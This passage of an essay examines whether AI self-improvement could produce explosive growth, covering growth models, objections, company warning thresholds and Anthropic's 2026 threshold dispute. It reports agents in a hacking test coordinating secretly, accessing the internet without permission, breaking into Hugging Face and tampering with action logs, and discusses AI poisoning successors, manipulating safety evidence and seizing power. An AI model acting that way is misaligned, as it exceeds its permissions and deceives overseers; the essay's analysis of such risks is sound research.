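He illustrates its importance with a scenario from Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI theorists. AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings. But if no cycle can take less than three months, they complete only five doublings in those four years, a 32-fold gain. After that, speed keeps doubling every three months, which is extremely fast, but the doubling time no longer shrinks.

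Ord proves that, however large the gains in each cycle, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycle time shrinks towards zero and does so quickly enough. Tadepalli's equations reach infinity whenever both conditions hold, but a minimum cycle time would prevent this. Progress could still accelerate for as long as the gains per cycle kept growing.

Three months is a realistic figure because large training runs can take at least that long, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can update an existing model much faster, and an agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds. Ord expects the improvements from such short cycles to run out quickly if nothing else changes, as seems to have happened with the hyperagents.

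He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines took over the work, then settle into steady exponential growth at machine speed, and eventually level off. He also argues that measurements over a few years can't establish whether growth will explode, because that depends on how returns behave at levels nobody has reached. Even an exact measurement of returns above 1 today would therefore be limited evidence about the long run.

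### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad doubts that rapid growth would last. He disputes the claim that self-improvement will make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

Ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad points out that the easier discoveries are made first, and even better researchers still face the harder ones that remain. But AI could also multiply the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the return to research effort in three areas of AI. At those values, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI taking over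 all the research, if no other bottleneck appeared. Thorstad could reply that these estimates describe past returns, and that even a slow decline would add up over many cycles.

He also makes the tenfold bottleneck calculation, which he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. To escape the bottleneck, AI must keep taking over the tasks that remain. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but nobody knows whether the hardest tasks will be automated in time.

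Thorstad's third reason is that hardware faces physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Better software avoids this problem for a while, and software has had plenty of room to improve. In a public contest to train a small language model, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Software must have limits too, but they may be far away.

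His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. The chess program Stockfish gained about 675 rating points between 2013 and 2026, or roughly 50 a year. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord notes, so the same gain multiplied the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent nearly fiftyfold. Neither ratings nor odds are clearly the right measure of intelligence, which weakens this objection.

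Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models that reason at length before answering. METR separately estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. These results count against the idea that growth is already slowing, but they cover only a few years, and Thorstad's doubts are about growth over many orders of magnitude.

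Public discoveries give him more support. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared progress in several fields. People had reported 36 security flaws in the program cURL by late June, compared with 9 in all of 2025, and mathematics had sped up too. But there was no clear acceleration in the work closest to self-improvement, seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including Stockfish and the language-model contest. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, so the public record probably understates what AI has done.

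### Benthall's argument from prediction

Sebastian Benthall takes a different approach in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He breaks intelligence into separate reasoning tasks and asks how far a system could improve at each one by changing itself. If even one essential task resists improvement, he argues, there will be no explosion. He chooses prediction, which he describes with Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

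Here $P(H)$ is the system's initial confidence in a hypothesis, called its prior, and $P(H \mid D)$ is its confidence after seeing the data $D$. $P(D \mid H)$ is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and $P(D)$ is how likely they are overall. A system could predict better in four ways:

- It could calculate the formula more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
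- It could start with a better prior, but it has no way to choose one without using data.
- It could get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system could not improve far by changing its own algorithms, though he says this isn't decisive. The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but he doesn't show that present systems are near them. With hardware held fixed, the cost of reaching a given GPQA score has been falling severalfold a year. A developer can also use results from old problems to give the next system a better prior for new ones.

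The need for data is the strongest part of Benthall's argument, and it affects some fields much more than others. An AI researcher can change a training program, run it and see the result on a computer, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. The argument is therefore weaker against rapid progress in AI research, which is all the growth models require, than against rapid progress in every field.

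### How broad the system must be

Tasks outside AI research don't appear in any of these conditions. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones affect whether algorithmic progress sustains itself. They think an acceleration might be confined to work that is easy to check, such as optimising programs, other coding and much of mathematics. A system could drive such an acceleration without being able to nurse a patient or run a school.

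Within AI research, though, AI has to cover a very wide range of the work. If 1% of the work stayed beyond AI forever, Tadepalli's capability condition would eventually fail. Before then, research output could grow up to a hundredfold with $\sigma = 0$, and by far more with $\sigma = 0.61$. A small gap in AI's abilities could therefore stop the process early or hardly matter for years, depending on how well large amounts of other work can substitute for the work AI can't do.

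Judgement is a likely candidate for that last 1%. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Current models are poor at choosing research problems. They also fail to recognise weak results in their own papers, which suggests that their lack of judgement extends beyond choosing problems.

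How general this judgement must be depends on the purpose of the research. A system built only to speed up AI research would have to judge which ideas would do so, and it could test many of them. To decide what future models should be able to do for doctors, lawyers and engineers, a system would need to understand a good deal about their work. The growth models require the first kind of judgement, which is broader than a chess program's but much narrower than general intelligence.

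## What the distinction changes for risk and for warning thresholds

A system could speed up AI progress without being generally intelligent, so a warning threshold set at general intelligence would probably trigger too late. Testing only for self-improvement would miss some dangerous systems and flag some harmless ones. It helps to separate the harm a system could do directly from the harm that the AI systems it produces could do.

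| System | Harm it could do itself | Harm from AI systems it produces |
|---|---|---|
| A Go program that trains on its own games | Almost none | Almost none, since it produces only a better Go player |
| A system good only at AI research | Limited | Potentially very large |
| A general system that doesn't improve itself | Potentially very large | Small, unless people use it for AI research |
| A general system that improves itself | Potentially very large | Potentially very large, with less time to respond |
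| A narrow system that never changes | Depends on what people connect it to | None |

### Dangerous without self-improvement

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger argued that the first AGI might be too complicated and messy to work out how to improve itself, but might still work out enough nanotechnology to kill everyone. They thought the main lesson of the previous decade was that people might "fumble their way to AGI" of this kind, although they still gave self-improvement a decent chance of playing an important early role.

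They also explain why researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written so much about recursive self-improvement around 2008. Many people then doubted that AI could far surpass humans, and self-improvement was one clear way it could. AlphaZero later surpassed people at board games without rewriting its code. A commenter disputes this history, noting that the institute had itself planned to build a seed AI. Either way, the danger depends on what a system can do.

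The same reasoning applies to the agent whose makers would keep it from improving itself. One of its intended jobs was to build nanotechnology, so it would have a very dangerous ability even without self-improvement.

Nanotechnology is speculative, but a milder example has already occurred. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate tests of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They didn't need to improve themselves to do any of this.

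Even a narrow system can be hard to control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that limited systems can cause serious problems if people deploy them widely enough or let them influence important decisions. The claim that such a system could cause human extinction is much stronger, because they argue that extinction would also require people to fail to stop the harm or recover from it.

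### A system that is good only at AI research

Such a system might know nothing about viruses or persuasion, and so pose little danger itself. But its job is to build better AI systems, and people would probably want some of those to be general. Chalmers's proof allowed for this, since a program could be good at creating systems with abilities it lacked itself.

The successor could be dangerous even if the researcher worked as intended, because its developers might have chosen a bad goal. The researcher could also have its own goals, and Chan and colleagues warn that such a system might "poison" the development of its successors. As people did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice a problem and would gradually lose the expertise to recognise one.

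A third danger exists even if no AI system misbehaves. The first state or company to reach an intelligence explosion might turn a small lead into a decisive one, for example in hacking, and rivals might attack early to prevent this.

The time people would have to respond depends partly on the order in which AI abilities arrive. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Defences against hacking could also improve at the speed of AI. Defences against disease are slower, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

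In practice, a system good only at AI research may be hard to build. The skills it needs to write and debug complicated software would also help it break into computers, so the "limited" entry in the table is probably optimistic.

### A general AI with specialists of its own

The economist Joshua Gans considers a general AI that has to build specialists in order to improve. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. In his model, anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, and the AI can spend resources to become stronger. It chooses its power $y$ to solve

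$$\max_{y} \; \pi_A\!\left( \int_0^{y} f(s)\,ds - c(y) \right)$$

where

- $y$ runs from 0, the weakest person's power, to 1, the strongest person's;
- $f(s)$ is the amount of resources held by people of strength $s$;
- $c(y)$ is the cost of reaching power $y$;
- $\pi_A$ turns the remaining resources into paper clips.

Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly over a scale of power from 0 to 1, and the AI uses $40y^2$ units to reach level $y$. Each increase in power then brings in more resources than it uses, so the AI takes everything and has 60 units left for paper clips. If reaching level $y$ uses $100y^2$ units, the AI stops halfway up the scale with 25 units left.

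This calculation assumes that the AI can make itself stronger. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with goals of their own, because specialists learn faster. To gain power, a paper-clip AI would need a specialist in gaining power. The specialist would become stronger than the paper-clip AI and put all its resources into gaining more power, leaving none for paper clips. The paper-clip AI would therefore lose everything by switching on the specialist, and if it were intelligent enough, it would foresee this and leave the specialist off.

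The general AI then has the same problem with its specialist that people have with the general AI. In both cases, the maker and the machine have different goals, the machine's goals require more than its maker can spare, and the machine is stronger. Salib later gave a similar reason for an AI not to build a successor, but Gans's argument is more specific because it concerns a narrow specialist.

Gans's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that an AI must hand the work of self-improvement to a specialist with a different goal. AlphaGo Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved without doing so. An AI that could make a specialist share its goal would also have no reason to hold back. The model also leaves out developers, who might switch on the specialist themselves. The argument is a good reason to doubt that every general AI would seek power through self-improvement, but it gives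 little support for relying on an AI to restrain itself.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

AI companies have published policies that set warning thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a threshold that the company considers met in either of two cases:

- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five.
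- The company sees or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, so that further acceleration seems likely.

The doubling is relative to both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain a year, the combined gain is ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

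In its history of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could have taken an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity rather than doubling the pace of progress. The difference is large, since Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes at least four times as much research labour.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher level if it can do research better than human scientists, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A lasting doubling of the pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's higher level.

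The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. One is for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with the past. The other is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

None of these thresholds requires general intelligence. Replacing a research staff takes broad ability, but only within research. The thresholds for pace don't specify any ability, so a collection of narrow tools could cross them by speeding up human researchers enough. These thresholds are more useful as warnings than a threshold for AGI because people can use them without first agreeing on what general intelligence is.

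Measuring pace also has disadvantages. A company may not be able to confirm an acceleration until months after it began, and must then work out how much of it AI caused. Anthropic partly avoids the delay by counting the acceleration it expects as well as what it has observed.

A threshold for AI research would also miss a general system that is dangerous without improving itself. Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for such dangers, including help with chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. The sabotage threshold requires only a "moderate capacity" to act independently and deceive people, along with extensive access to sensitive systems. Anthropic pays special attention to AI research because automating it could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

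Crossing the research threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic recommends that any company that crosses it make a strong case that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models don't have dangerous goals. It adds that by then AI systems may have produced much of the evidence for that case, and might have manipulated it. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because less careful companies could overtake one that paused. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has, or is about to have, a model over the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

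### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a factor above two was plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from one of the company's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

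On the scale of Anthropic's example, progress at 1.97 times the normal pace means a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at twice the normal pace. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two gains. METR's later estimate was also compatible with either answer.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger is. A day later, Cotra went further and argued that METR's findings on the pace of progress and its causes meant Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious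 bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which supports the part of the definition about further acceleration.

Anthropic's position changed within about a week. While preparing to sell shares to the public, the company told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold. At that point it had not judged any current model to have met it, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. It also said that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

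On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen current models do. A document about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first describes the company's expected progress and the second describes one model.

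The two statements also show a difficulty with using pace as a threshold, because pace is a property of a company's research rather than of a single model. Yet Anthropic's policy automatically requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company judges to be over the threshold. Its decision about future models therefore doesn't seem to trigger that requirement for Mythos 5.2. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, can still request a review of any report.

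By mid-November, Anthropic and its critics agreed that the company had met the threshold under the policy's wording. They had not settled when that happened or whether the doubling had already occurred. Outsiders cannot easily judge because much of METR's evidence remains confidential. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most information about the technology and its risks has come from the companies developing it.

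### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people about automated AI research in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole process. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The research papers that agents wrote in 2026 suggest this was too optimistic, since the agents handled the engineering but couldn't tell that their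 results were weak.

The participants disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. Company researchers may know more about the latest systems, but some may also have joined a company because they already expected rapid progress.

They also disagreed about whether the public would get to use the models that do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep these models to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected companies to withhold the models mostly said a release would help competitors, or that the chips would be worth more for research. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. On the other side, a startup founder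 argued that companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that investors want growing revenue.

These numbers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. They looked for some participants among people who had published on self-improvement and found others through personal recommendations, so people who already took the subject seriously were probably overrepresented. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

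Almost all the participants wanted companies to be more open about their research, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response if a company crossed them. One proposal, from an international meeting in Beijing, is that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Read literally, this would cover a Go program that trains on its own games, but not a general system that was already dangerous and never changed.
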